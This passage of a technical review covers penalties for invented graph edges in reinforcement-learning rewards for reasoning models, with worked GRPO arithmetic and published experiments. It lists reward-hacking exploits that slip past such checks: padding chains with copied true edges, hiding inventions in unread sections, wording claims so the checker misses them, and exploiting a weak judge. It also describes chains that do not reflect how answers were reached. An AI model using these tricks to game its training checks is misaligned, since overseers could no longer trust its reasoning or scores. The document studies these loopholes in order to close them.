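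The swapped model is an extreme case, because it was trained to write an irrelevant chain. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results for Qwen3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, after the same kinds of training. The experiment shows that a model can reach a right answer while writing a chain full of inventions, and that the chain may omit whatever produced the answer. More generally, training a model to pass a check on its chain can change the chain more than the model's behaviour.

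### What the rest of the reward pays for

Even if the check catches every invented node and edge, the penalty is only one part of the total reward, so it has to outweigh the points for a correct answer and true steps.

The penalty sometimes makes inventing an edge score worse than an honest failure. If the only step for question A is "0–2 is an edge", the response scores 0.1 − 2 + 1 = −0.9, less than a wrong answer with true steps. But with three true steps beside the invented one, the response scores 0.6375. The table labels an exploit "closed" if it scores worse than an honest failure, and "dearer" if the penalty lowers its score but it can still score better than one.

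| Exploit | Effect of the penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step chain that asserts the needed edge | Closed | It scores −0.9 even with the right answer |
| An invented path as a shortest-path answer | Closed | It loses 2 points in full, while giving no path loses none |
| An invented edge among several true steps | Dearer | Averaging dilutes the penalty |
| Naming the right nodes around an invented edge | Dearer | The names earn nothing unless the step is true |
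| A second invented edge in the same step | Untouched | The step loses 2 points however many it contains |
| An invented edge in the thoughts section | Untouched | The program never reads that section |
| A wrong weight on a real edge | Untouched | The step only misses its 0.05 bonus |
| A forgotten edge | Untouched | The chain names nothing that the graph lacks |
| Empty or irrelevant true steps before a guess | Untouched | Each step earns the full bonus |
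| A bare "so they are connected" | Untouched | The claim names no edge to look up |

### Adding checks of the inference

A defender of the penalty could reply that it was never meant to work alone. When a graph is given in full, a program can check much more than whether the nodes and edges mentioned exist. It can test whether "node 1 has no neighbour but 0" is true, and designers could penalise false claims of this kind by more than the loss of a 0.05 bonus.

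A program could also test whether the cited edges justify the answer. If the answer is yes, it would look for a path made only of cited edges. If the answer is no, it would check that the chain accounts for every edge at every node it reaches. The guess on question B, which cites only 3–4 and 4–5, fails this test. A chain that answers question A with edge 0–2 passes, because that edge would connect the nodes if it existed. Only the existence check catches that mistake. Each check catches errors that the other misses, which is the best reason to keep the penalty. Together with a check of the answer, they would deal with most of the exploits in the table. They would not cover the unread thoughts, and they could not show that the written argument produced the answer.

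Outside graph problems, checking the inference usually requires a trained judge, which brings back the grey zone. Mikhaylov and colleagues used such a judge to train their agent, a small program that walks along a knowledge graph's edges and some added links between similar entities. After each walk, a language model gave the collected facts 1 point if they proved the claim, 0.5 if they were merely relevant and 0 otherwise. The comparison agent earned its main reward for reaching a right answer. Another model then used the facts the agents had found to answer 150 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents.

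The judged agent led to a score of 0.697 and the comparison agent to 0.677, a gap equivalent to three questions. When the researchers added the results of an ordinary graph search, the scores rose to 0.810 and 0.767. The benefit depended on the judge. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the agent did worse than ordinary search. With a 128-billion-parameter judge, it did only slightly better than with the 24-billion-parameter judge used for the main results. The smallest judge also gave the highest rewards, and Mikhaylov and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been able to exploit its errors.

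Discouraging unsound methods can also suppress sound ones. Ren and colleagues instructed models to abstain if they could not give a proper derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, their strictest instruction lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. Most of the lost correct answers had relied on unsound methods, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

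### Reasoning that a program executes

Another approach is to let a program carry out the reasoning the model writes. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026), four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters learned to write a computational graph in which each node is either a number or an operation on other nodes. A program runs the graph and takes the value of the last node as the answer, so the model cannot make arithmetic errors. For proof tasks, the graph instead shows which facts support which conclusions.

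After training on worked examples, the models went through GRPO with a reward made up of these parts:

| Part | Tasks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | All | +2 if valid, −2 if not |
| Result of running the graph | Arithmetic | 3 if right, 1 if within 10%, 0.5 if within 20%, otherwise −0.5 to −2 |
| Overlap with a reference graph | Arithmetic | 1 for each shared value, or a deduction if the graph is empty or invalid |
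| Facts used | Proofs | 2 × F1 − 1 |
| Steps used | Proofs | 3 × F1 − 1.5 |

For the facts, F1 is twice the number of correctly cited facts, divided by the number cited plus the number in the reference proof. On question A, the reference proof would use edges 0–1 and 1–2, and citing exactly these earns 1 point. Adding the irrelevant edge 3–4 lowers the score to 0.6, leaving out 1–2 lowers it to 0.33, and citing only the invented edge 0–2 gives −1. This single term penalises invented, forgotten and irrelevant edges. However, it requires a reference proof, and a valid proof by another route loses points.

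The arithmetic reward has no penalty for invented elements. If a problem mentions 12 apples and the model writes 15, the program computes with 15. Extra numbers lower the reward only if they change the result, and a result within 10% of the right one still earns a point. Wrong operations or formulas accounted for 72% to 87% of failures on one set of word problems, but Senatorov and colleagues include wrong input numbers in that category, so the share of failures involving invented numbers is unknown.

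The next table gives average accuracy over the four models.

| Test | Graphs, worked examples only | Graphs, then GRPO | Free text with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ (school word problems with altered arithmetic) | 33% | 35% | 8% |
| iGSM (generated word problems) | 47% | 59% | 32% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 14% | 19% | 61% |
| Entailment (science proofs) | 9% | 13% | 0% |
| ProofWriter (logic proofs) | 48% | 61% | 10% |

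Reinforcement learning improved the graphs on every test. The comparison with free text is less fair on the two proof tests, because responses had to match the reference proof and the free-text models were not trained to do this. On MATH the graphs did far worse. Senatorov and colleagues partly attribute this to memorised solutions, which help free text more, but many competition problems also do not reduce to a short series of arithmetic operations.

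Rewarding the content of the steps made no measurable difference in the only experiment that tested it. On GSM8k+, Qwen3-4B scored 43.9% with the full reward and 44.0% without the overlap term, which rewards that content. Removing the format or result term lowered accuracy by just over one point, which is about as much as scores vary between runs.

GSM8k+ also produced the clearest mismatch between a model's chain and its answer. For each problem, the researchers changed the meanings of the four arithmetic symbols and explained the new meanings in the prompt. In a separate experiment, the models also had to state an answer after the graph, and earned up to 3 points for a correct answer and 3 for matching the graph's result. Running Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right answer 44.3% of the time, but its stated answers were right only 0.2% of the time. 42.0% of the stated answers were correct for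 the original problems, which use ordinary arithmetic.

Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model recalled memorised answers, but it could instead have applied ordinary arithmetic to its own graph, which would give the original answer about as often. Checking whether it stated the original answer even when its graph was wrong would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a good graph did not determine the stated answer, and points for agreement did not fix this. One likely reason is that when every rollout in a group states the wrong answer, they all get the same points for the answer, so GRPO cancels those points.

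If the program's result is the final answer, this split no longer matters, because the graph produces the answer by construction. The remaining risk is that the model has put the wrong numbers or operations into the graph.

### Decoding restricted to real paths

A program can also prevent invented edges while the model writes. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) first collects every path of up to two edges that starts from an entity in the question. It stores them in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same beginning share a branch. While the model writes a path, the program blocks any token that would depart from the stored paths. The model then writes a possible answer without restriction. It produces ten paths this way, each with an answer, and a second model uses them to give the final answer.

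The restriction therefore ensures that every path is real. To measure its effect, Luo and colleagues removed it and tested the system on two sets of questions about Freebase, a large knowledge graph. On the harder set, CWQ, accuracy hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the right answers still came with a real path. The model had trained on real paths, but it still invented edges without the restriction. On the easier set, WebQSP, both accuracy and the share of right answers with a real path fell.

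The restriction doesn't make the paths relevant. When asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, the restricted model followed an edge to one of his children and another to the child's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right, but two people having a child together doesn't mean they are married. The Ramanujan example has the same fault. When Luo and colleagues took the answers directly from the ten paths, without the second model, precision on CWQ was 32.8%, so most of the answers were wrong even though the paths were real.

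Other systems restrict less. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) makes the model write real facts but leaves the text between them, where the model draws inferences, unrestricted. *NaviGATE* (2026) restricts the output to the names of entities in the graph, which rules out invented nodes but not invented edges. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, notes that even a valid path may not fit the question. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues more generally that a restriction usually leaves both good and bad combinations of reasoning and answer available, so its effect on accuracy is hard to predict.

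On question B, a restricted model could write the path 0, 1, 2 but could not continue to node 3, so it could not write the false path 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. But a path cannot show that two nodes are disconnected. The model would have to draw that conclusion in unrestricted text, where it could still write yes.

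## How large the penalty should be and how it is averaged

Zhang and colleagues subtract 2 points for a step with an invented node or edge, add 0.05 for a correct step and add 1 for a right answer. They give no reason for these values and tested no others. Their effect depends on how the program combines the step scores, the model's confidence in each claim, and how GRPO rescales the total. The worked examples below use arithmetic to show which responses earn more reward. They are not experiments, and a model in training may not learn to produce those responses.

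### How averaging dilutes the penalty

Suppose a chain has n steps, k of them contain an invented element, and the rest are correct. The average step score is then

step term = (0.05 × (n − k) − 2 × k) / n = 0.05 − 2.05 × k/n

The reward for the steps depends only on k/n, the share that are invented. A right answer in the right format adds 1.1, for a total of 1.15 − 2.05 × k/n. A wrong answer whose steps are all true scores 0.15. A right answer with invented steps therefore scores higher whenever k/n is below 1/2.05, or about 0.49.

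The table shows what a single invented step costs in chains of different lengths.

| Steps in the chain | Cost of one invented step | Total with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.050 | −0.900 |
| 2 | 1.025 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 0.638 |
| 10 | 0.205 | 0.945 |
| 20 | 0.103 | 1.048 |

A model can easily pad its chain by copying real edges from the prompt. On question A, a chain that asserts edge 0–2 and then restates real edges until it has 20 steps loses only about 0.10 points.

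A larger penalty doesn't solve this. For one invented step in 20 to cancel the reward for a right answer, the penalty would have to be about 20 points. A one-step chain with an invented edge would then score about −19, and scores that extreme cause trouble under GRPO.

Adding up the step scores would be no better, since 40 copied edges would pay for one invention.

### Penalising the whole response once

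The program could instead subtract 2 points once from any response that contains an invented element. A right answer with an invention would then score at most 1.15 − 2 = −0.85, however long the chain. Every response without inventions scores at least 0, so a response with an invention would always score lower than one without. Any flat penalty above 1.15 has this effect.

The flat penalty has two drawbacks. It doesn't grow after a chain's first invention, so further inventions go unpenalised, as they nearly do when a chain is scored by its worst step. It also penalises long chains more, because each extra claim is another chance to invent something. If 2% of a model's claims are inventions, scattered at random, a flat penalty of 2 deducts an average of 0.37 points from a ten-claim chain and 1.11 points from a forty-claim chain. Averaging the penalty over all claims would deduct an average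 of only 0.04 points from either chain.

This could reward guessing more than careful work. On a yes-or-no question, a guess with no claims earns 0.5 points on average. Suppose a careful chain of 40 claims always reaches the right answer. Under the flat penalty, it earns more than the guess on average only if fewer than about 0.7% of its claims are invented. For a chain of ten claims, the limit is about 2.8%.

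A compromise is to deduct a large amount for the first invented element and a small amount for each further one, up to a cap. Padding the chain would not dilute the large deduction, and the small deductions would still discourage more inventions. The large deduction would also discourage long chains, so it should be no bigger than necessary.

### How sure a model has to be

A penalty also determines how confident a model should be before it makes a claim. Suppose a true claim earns g points, a false one costs λ points and saying nothing earns 0. If the claim is true with probability p, stating it earns on average

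p × g − (1 − p) × λ

This is positive only when p is greater than λ/(λ + g), the break-even confidence. Only the ratio of penalty to bonus matters.

| Points for a true claim | Points lost for a false claim | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 90.9% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 97.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |

If the program added the step scores, Zhang and colleagues' values would mean that a model should state an edge only if it is at least 97.6% sure of it. Their program averages the scores instead, which changes the calculation.

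A chain of n correct steps already has the highest possible average, 0.05. Another step that is certainly true leaves the average unchanged. A step that is true with probability p changes it on average by

−2.05 × (1 − p) / (n + 1)

This is negative for any p below 1, so the break-even confidence for adding a step to a clean chain is effectively 100%, and even a step with p = 1 doesn't raise the average. Averaging favours short chains because steps differ in reliability, and a model can raise its score by keeping only the safest ones. If every step were equally reliable, the expected average would be the same at any length.

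Averaging becomes more lenient as the share of invented steps in a chain grows. If k of the n steps are invented, another step raises the expected average whenever p is greater than 1 − k/n. With one invented step in four, adding a claim raises the expected average even if the model is only 76% sure of it.

The pressure towards short chains is limited because steps also help the model find the answer. If a clean four-step chain gains a fifth step with a 90% chance of being true, it loses 0.041 points on average. The step is still worth adding if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 4.1 percentage points. Averaging mainly discourages steps that contribute little to the answer, such as double-checking an edge.

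### Penalties for wrong answers

The same trade-off arises when a model answers factual questions from memory. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". With no penalty, the break-even confidence is zero, so guessing always has the better expected score. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

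"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the test instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the break-even formula solved for λ with g = 1. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 matches a target of about 67%.

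Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with how researchers score tests. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar penalty to GRPO training. Its reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, so the break-even confidence is 50%. The paper compares this with a two-valued reward that gives −1 to anything but a right answer, including declining.

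The table gives averages over four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers, then of wrong answers. The model declined to answer the rest.

| Model | Before training | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
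| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

The three-valued reward cut the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 percentage points relative to the two-valued reward, but it also lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points. The models mostly gave up answers that were unlikely to be right. If the two versions would otherwise have answered alike, only 12% to 22% of the abandoned answers would have been correct, well under the 50% needed for answering to score as well as declining. The loss of accuracy was more severe on MuSiQue, a set of hard multi-step questions. Without documents, Qwen declined to answer about 91% of the questions and answered 3.6% correctly, compared with 13.2% under the two-valued reward.

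Wei and colleagues rank the methods by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This score weights right and wrong answers the same way their reward does, so it favours the model trained on that reward. But the result doesn't depend much on these weights. In all four settings, the three-valued reward scores highest as long as a wrong answer subtracts at least 0.3 times as much as a right answer adds.

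GRPO complicates the 50% figure because it compares each response with its group. A refusal has a positive advantage only if the group's mean reward is below zero, that is, when wrong answers outnumber right ones. In a group with two wrong answers, one right answer and one refusal, the refusal's advantage is +0.30. With two right answers and one wrong, it is −0.30. The sampled responses therefore estimate how likely the model is to be right, and training encourages refusals only where that estimate is below one half.

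A fixed penalty suits only one attitude to risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a model trained this way cannot adapt when one user wants a best guess and another wants only near-certain answers. It instead trains models to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. Models trained with an earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, did not learn to behave differently at different targets.

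These experiments score final answers to factual questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about steps in a graph problem. A high break-even confidence should do less harm in graph problems, because the prompt contains the graph and a model that is unsure can recheck the edge list. But if a model answering question A still leaves out edge 1–2 because it is only 95% sure of it, it may conclude that no path exists. The penalty would then have replaced an occasional invented edge with an omitted one, which the lookup doesn't detect.

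### What GRPO does to the size of the penalty

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the size of the penalty cancels out if rollouts differ only in whether they are penalised. If four rollouts all reach the right answer but one contains an invented edge, that one has an advantage of −1.73 and the other three have +0.58 each, whether the penalty is 0.1 points or 20.

Padding therefore offers little protection in such a group. An invented step in a 20-step chain lowers the reward by only 0.10 points, but if the other rollouts have identical rewards, GRPO still gives the rollout the same advantage of −1.73. This case becomes more common later in training, when most answers are right.

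The size of the penalty also matters when the answers differ. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and any response with an invention loses a flat penalty P. Four rollouts, one of each kind, then have rewards of 1 (right, no invention), 1 − P (right, with an invention), 0 (wrong, no invention) and −P (wrong, with an invention). The table shows their advantages.

| Rollout | P = 0 | P = 0.5 | P = 1 | P = 2 | P = 20 |
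|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no invention | +1.00 | +1.34 | +1.41 | +1.34 | +1.05 |
| Right answer, invention | +1.00 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| Wrong answer, no invention | −1.00 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.95 |
| Wrong answer, invention | −1.00 | −1.34 | −1.41 | −1.34 | −1.05 |

A right answer with an invention and a wrong answer without one score the same at P = 1, where the penalty equals the points for a right answer. Training reinforces right answers that rest on inventions below that value, and wrong answers without inventions above it. At P = 20, it reinforces wrong answers without inventions nearly as much as right ones without inventions. Under Zhang and colleagues' averaging, one invented step in four subtracts about 0.51 points, so their nominal penalty of 2 behaves like the column for P = 0.5.

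A very large penalty also makes the difference between right and wrong answers in the rest of the group matter much less. In the next example, four of eight rollouts are right and earn 1 point, three are wrong and earn 0, and one is wrong and contains an invented node or edge.

| Reward of the penalised rollout | Advantage, right | Advantage, wrong | Advantage, penalised | Gap between right and wrong |
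|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| −2 | +0.77 | −0.26 | −2.32 | 1.03 |
| −5 | +0.59 | +0.07 | −2.57 | 0.53 |
| −20 | +0.44 | +0.29 | −2.64 | 0.15 |

Moving the penalised reward from −2 to −20 makes the advantage of the rollout with the invention only 14% more negative, because one rollout in a group of eight cannot have an advantage below −2.65. The same change shrinks the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers by 86%. Once the penalised reward falls below −4, the group mean becomes negative and wrong answers receive positive advantages. The model would then learn to avoid inventions but little about solving the problem.

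### Normalising each reward separately

One way around this is to normalise the rewards before adding them. *GDPO* (2026) introduced the method, whose full name is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It works in three stages:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean for that reward and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Add the results to get one advantage per rollout.
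3. Normalise these sums across the whole training batch, so that their scale does not grow with the number of rewards.

Normalising each reward separately addresses a loss of information in GRPO, which *GDPO* and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) both describe. GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them, so different combinations can produce the same advantage. In a group of two rollouts, if one is right with no inventions and the other is wrong with an invention, GRPO gives them +1 and −1. If both are right and only one has an invention, GRPO gives the same advantages, although the rollouts now differ in one respect instead of two. Separate normalisation gives values, before the batch stage, of +2 and −2 in the first case and +1 and −1 in the second.

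In the group of eight, it gives +1.38 to right answers, −0.62 to clean wrong answers and −3.65 to the penalised rollout, again before batch normalisation. The gap between right and clean wrong answers stays at 2 for any penalty. Batch normalisation then rescales every gap by the same factor, so their proportions don't change.

The size of the penalty, P, no longer has any effect, so a designer has to control its influence another way. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a search agent, multiplies each normalised reward by a weight before adding the results. With a weight w on the penalty, the penalised rollout in the group of eight gets −1 − 2.65w, so doubling w doubles the penalty's contribution.

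Separate normalisation can still exaggerate rare events. If one rollout in 64 contains an invention, its penalty component is −7.9 before weighting, while the answer component is ±1 when half the answers are right. A weight that works early in training, when inventions are common, may be too strong later.

*GDPO* reports that its method improved both response format and correctness more than GRPO did on a tool-calling task. No experiment has yet applied the method to a penalty for invented graph elements.

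### Keeping the penalty below the answer

Liu and colleagues, whose *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* rewards the shape of a reasoning graph, wanted to stop a well-shaped graph from making up for a wrong answer. Their solution, called stratified clipping, splits each group into right and wrong answers. The secondary rewards can then only help right answers and only hurt wrong ones:

advantage of a right answer = (1 − share right) + max(0, secondary reward − its mean among right answers)

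advantage of a wrong answer = −(share right) + min(0, secondary reward − its mean among wrong answers)

"Share right" is the fraction of the group with the right answer. The advantage is therefore never negative for a right answer or positive for a wrong one. The formulas also don't divide by the standard deviation, so a secondary reward of a given size has the same weight in every group.

The table shows how much this mattered for Qwen3-8B-Base, in percentages of correct answers on three sets of mathematics problems.

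| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in graph form | 81.60 | 75.00 | 40.00 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 88.75 | 79.85 | 43.80 |
| Graph rewards without stratified clipping | 84.15 | 76.20 | 32.50 |
| Graph rewards with stratified clipping | 91.20 | 82.50 | 46.67 |

Without clipping, the graph rewards did worse than ordinary GRPO on all three sets, and on AIME24 they left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. The same rewards with clipping gave the best results. This is direct evidence that how secondary rewards enter the advantage can determine whether they help or harm. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 46.67% to 32.50% is about four problems, but the methods rank in the same order on the other two sets.

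The experiment replaced the whole formula at once, so the gain could come from separating right and wrong answers, from the clipping, or from dropping the division. None of the rewards in the experiment penalised invented nodes or edges.

Stratified clipping protects accuracy by putting a floor under right answers, but that floor would be a serious weakness for an invention penalty because it cannot actively discourage an invention that leads to a right answer. With the four rollouts above and P = 2, the advantages would be +1.5 for the clean right answer, +0.5 for the right answer with an invention, −0.5 for the clean wrong answer and −1.5 for the wrong answer with an invention. The order is the same for any P. A chain that answers question A correctly by asserting edge 0–2 would still be reinforced whenever some of the group answered wrongly, and its advantage would be zero if everyone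 answered correctly.

### How other designers set their penalties

Three other systems build a hallucination penalty into a reward in different ways, but all use trained detectors instead of an exact lookup.

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, subtract a penalty from the reward for answering questions about supplied documents. A small detector reads the model's internal activity and gives each answer a risk score H between 0 and 1. The reward is

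reward = F1 score − λ × H

The penalty weight λ is 0.08, chosen on a development set of questions kept apart from the final test. The highest risk score therefore subtracts at most 8 points of F1 on a 100-point scale. A small weight is sensible because the detector is weak. Given one true and one false answer, it would give the false one the higher risk only about 76% of the time.

They also report results for several settings on RAGTruth, a set of questions designed to reveal unsupported claims. Recall measures how much of the relevant information an answer contains, and exact match requires the reference answer.

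| Setting | Recall | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 43.82 | 35.96 | 44.42 |
| λ = 0.04 | 47.98 | 35.03 | 46.96 |
| λ = 0.08 | 48.08 | 38.18 | 47.89 |
| λ = 0.08, risk scores shuffled between answers | 38.20 | 37.50 | 46.21 |

Shuffling keeps the penalties the same size but assigns them to answers at random. Recall fell sharply, which suggests that the real scores contained useful information. But F1 still rose by about half as much as it did with the real penalties, and exact match by more than two thirds as much. Either random penalties help on these measures, or results vary enough between runs to explain these gains.

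The best λ was also the largest tested, so a higher value might have worked better. The penalty was meant to reduce the share of answers with unsupported claims, but Jia and colleagues do not report how that share changed with λ. They report that it was 21% for their full method and 32% for the strongest competing method.

A penalty can also multiply the reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train robots inside a learned simulator that predicts video of what each action will do. The hallucinations here are the simulator's unrealistic predictions, not the robot's claims. A detector gives each short stretch of video a score H, and the reward becomes

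reward = (1 − α × H) × original reward

Chen and colleagues compared penalties of α = 0.1, 0.3 and 1 on three groups of tasks. α = 0.3 worked best on two of them, while the group with the worst hallucinations did best with α = 1, reaching a success rate of 66.2%. Improvement was slowest with α = 0.1 in all three groups. They picked the best α for each group using the same benchmark on which they report their results, which tends to make the method look better than it is. Their main results list 61.6% for the group that reached 66.2% in the comparison, and they don't explain the difference.

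A multiplied penalty would be too weak for graph questions. A wrong answer scores 0 with or without invented nodes and edges, so the penalty would not discourage them when the answer is wrong. A right answer with an invention would score 1 − α × H, which is never below 0 as long as α is at most 1. Multiplying makes more sense for the simulator, where H measures how far to trust a reward.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, grade the penalty by severity. Their model answers questions about satellite and aerial images, a detector looks for claims that the image does not support, and the model may then revise its response. Three types of hallucination have a severity of 1, while four others range from 0.2 to 0.4. The worst type present determines most of the score, and each further type costs a little more, up to a cap. The final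 reward is a weighted sum:

- 0.40 for a right answer
- 0.20 for how free the final response is of hallucinations
- 0.20 for how much the revision reduced them
- 0.10 for the format
- 0.10 for not spoiling a right answer during revision

The two terms about hallucinations add up to 0.40, so together they can match the points for a right answer but never exceed them.

All else being equal, the improvement term rewards a response more for inventing something and repairing it than for getting it right at once. A response that begins with a severe hallucination and then removes it receives the full 0.20, while one with no hallucinations from the start receives only 0.10 because it shows no change. During training, final responses contained fewer and fewer hallucinations, but the rate in initial responses stayed high, which the researchers attribute to difficult training questions. The incentive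 could be another cause, and giving clean initial responses the full 0.20 would test that.

A model could also gain by writing responses that the detector fails to process. The program gives a missing diagnosis a score of 0.50, while a response with any detected hallucination scores at most 0.475.

The next table compares the published designs.

| Design | Form | Sizes | How the designers chose them |
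|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, graph problems | Added to the reward, averaged over steps | −2 for an invention, +0.05 for a true step, +1 for a right answer | No reason given |
| Wei and colleagues, factual questions | Three values for the whole answer | +1, 0 and −1 | Equal weights by default, compared with a two-valued reward |
| Jia and colleagues, questions about documents | Subtracted from the reward | 0.08 × risk score | Tuned on a development set |
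| Chen and colleagues, robots | Multiplied with the reward | α = 0.3 or 1 | Best of three values for each group of tasks |
| Liu and colleagues, aerial images | Graded by severity, then added | Two terms of 0.20 each | Fixed weights; the main ablations vary training stages only |
| Liu and colleagues, reasoning graphs | Clipped within right and wrong answers | Weighted shape rewards; no invention penalty | Formula guarantees that the answer comes first |

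The penalties are not comparable across rows. A penalty of 0.08 under PPO may have more influence than a penalty of 2 averaged over 20 steps, and GRPO can erase the difference between them. A value copied from another system is therefore little better than a guess, and designers need to test it in the setting where they will use it.

### A procedure for tuning the penalty

The arithmetic narrows the range worth testing but cannot pick a value, because it doesn't show how often a model invents elements or how quickly it learns to pad. A reasonable procedure for graphs given in full is as follows:

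1. Decide how to combine the steps before choosing a size. For a penalty that padding cannot dilute, apply it once per response, with a small extra deduction for each further invention.
2. Test penalties on both sides of the points for a right answer. If a right answer earns 1, suitable values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The run at 0 is essential, because it shows what the rest of the reward achieves alone.
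3. Keep the bonus for true steps fixed during the sweep, since the break-even confidence depends on the ratio between the two. Then repeat the best setting without the bonus.
4. Train several times at each value. Some of Zhang and colleagues' runs collapsed, and a single run cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that kind of instability.
5. At regular intervals, measure the number of invented elements, accuracy, chain length and the number of claims on development questions. Count inventions both per claim and per chain, and include any part of the response that the reward ignores.
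6. Record how often a right answer with an invention receives a positive advantage. This takes almost no extra computation and shows whether the penalty is actually working against such answers.

The measurements have to be read together, because each can improve for a bad reason.

| Inventions per claim | Accuracy | Chain length | Number of claims | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Holds or rises | Holds | Holds | The model reads the graph more accurately |
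| Fall | Holds | Rises | Rises | True padding hides the inventions; the count per chain will show it |
| Fall | Holds | Falls | Falls | The model states less and may be guessing |
| Fall | Holds | Holds | Falls | The model words its claims so that the program misses them |
| Fall | Falls | Falls | Falls | The penalty is too large, and the model withholds edges it needs |
| Hold | Rises | Holds | Holds | Another part of the reward caused the gain |

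Reading a sample of chains by hand can confirm the explanation, especially where the program may be missing claims. Accuracy should also be reported separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no, because inventing an edge can produce a false yes, while leaving out a real one can produce a false no.

If the best result comes from the largest or smallest penalty tested, the range should extend until results get worse on both sides. Among values that perform about equally well, the smallest is the safest choice, since larger penalties weaken the signal from right and wrong answers, discourage long chains, and do more harm if the detector raises false alarms. The chosen value then needs one final test on new graphs, including some larger than those used in training, where a model must make more claims and so has more chances to invent an edge.

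## Penalising invented claims when no complete list of facts exists

An edge lookup works because the prompt contains the whole graph. For most factual questions, the facts come from an incomplete knowledge graph or from text such as Wikipedia articles, so a claim's absence from the source is only weak evidence that the model invented it.

*Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asks which country imports from Japan and has the ISO number 736. The expected answer is Sudan, but the graph in the prompt contains no ISO numbers. If a model writes "Sudan's ISO number is 736", it states something the question takes for granted. An edge lookup would still flag the claim as invented, even though the prompt allows the model to use its own knowledge where the graph is insufficient. A claim can therefore be supported by the graph, contradicted by it or neither,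 and a designer has to decide how much to penalise claims that are neither.

Matching names is also difficult because a person, film or brain region can have several names, unlike a numbered node, and different things can have similar names. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, found that their trained model confused NMDA with AMPA receptors, and the ventral with the dorsal striatum. Loose matching would miss such errors, while strict matching would flag synonyms as inventions.

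Judging whether a passage supports a sentence also requires some understanding of both. Designers usually give this job to another model, which makes mistakes of its own.

### Judging each sentence against evidence

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, propose a training method called Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). Each factual training question comes with Wikipedia passages as evidence. A detector compares every sentence of the chain with the passages and gives it a score:

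- +1 if the evidence entails the sentence
- 0 if the evidence neither entails nor contradicts it
- −1 if the evidence contradicts it

reward = points for the answer (1 or 0) + average sentence score

The zero score is meant for phrases such as "Wait", which state no fact, but it also applies to invented claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. If a passage gives a director's birth year but not the birthplace, an invented birthplace scores 0. That zero slightly lowers a positive average, but a claim that contradicts the passage would lower it far more.

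FSPO then adjusts the GRPO advantage, A, sentence by sentence. Li and Ng state this as a set of rules for reversing signs, which amounts to the following:

advantage of an entailed sentence = |A|

advantage of a contradicted sentence = −|A|

advantage of any other sentence = A

Suppose a group has two rollouts of four sentences each. The first reaches the right answer with two entailed sentences, one neutral and one contradicted, so its reward is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The second reaches a wrong answer with four entailed sentences, so its reward is 1. Their advantages are +1 and −1. After the adjustment, training discourages the contradicted sentence without discouraging the good ones around it, which a penalty on the whole response cannot do. However, the adjustment also gives all four sentences that led to the wrong answer an advantage of +1.

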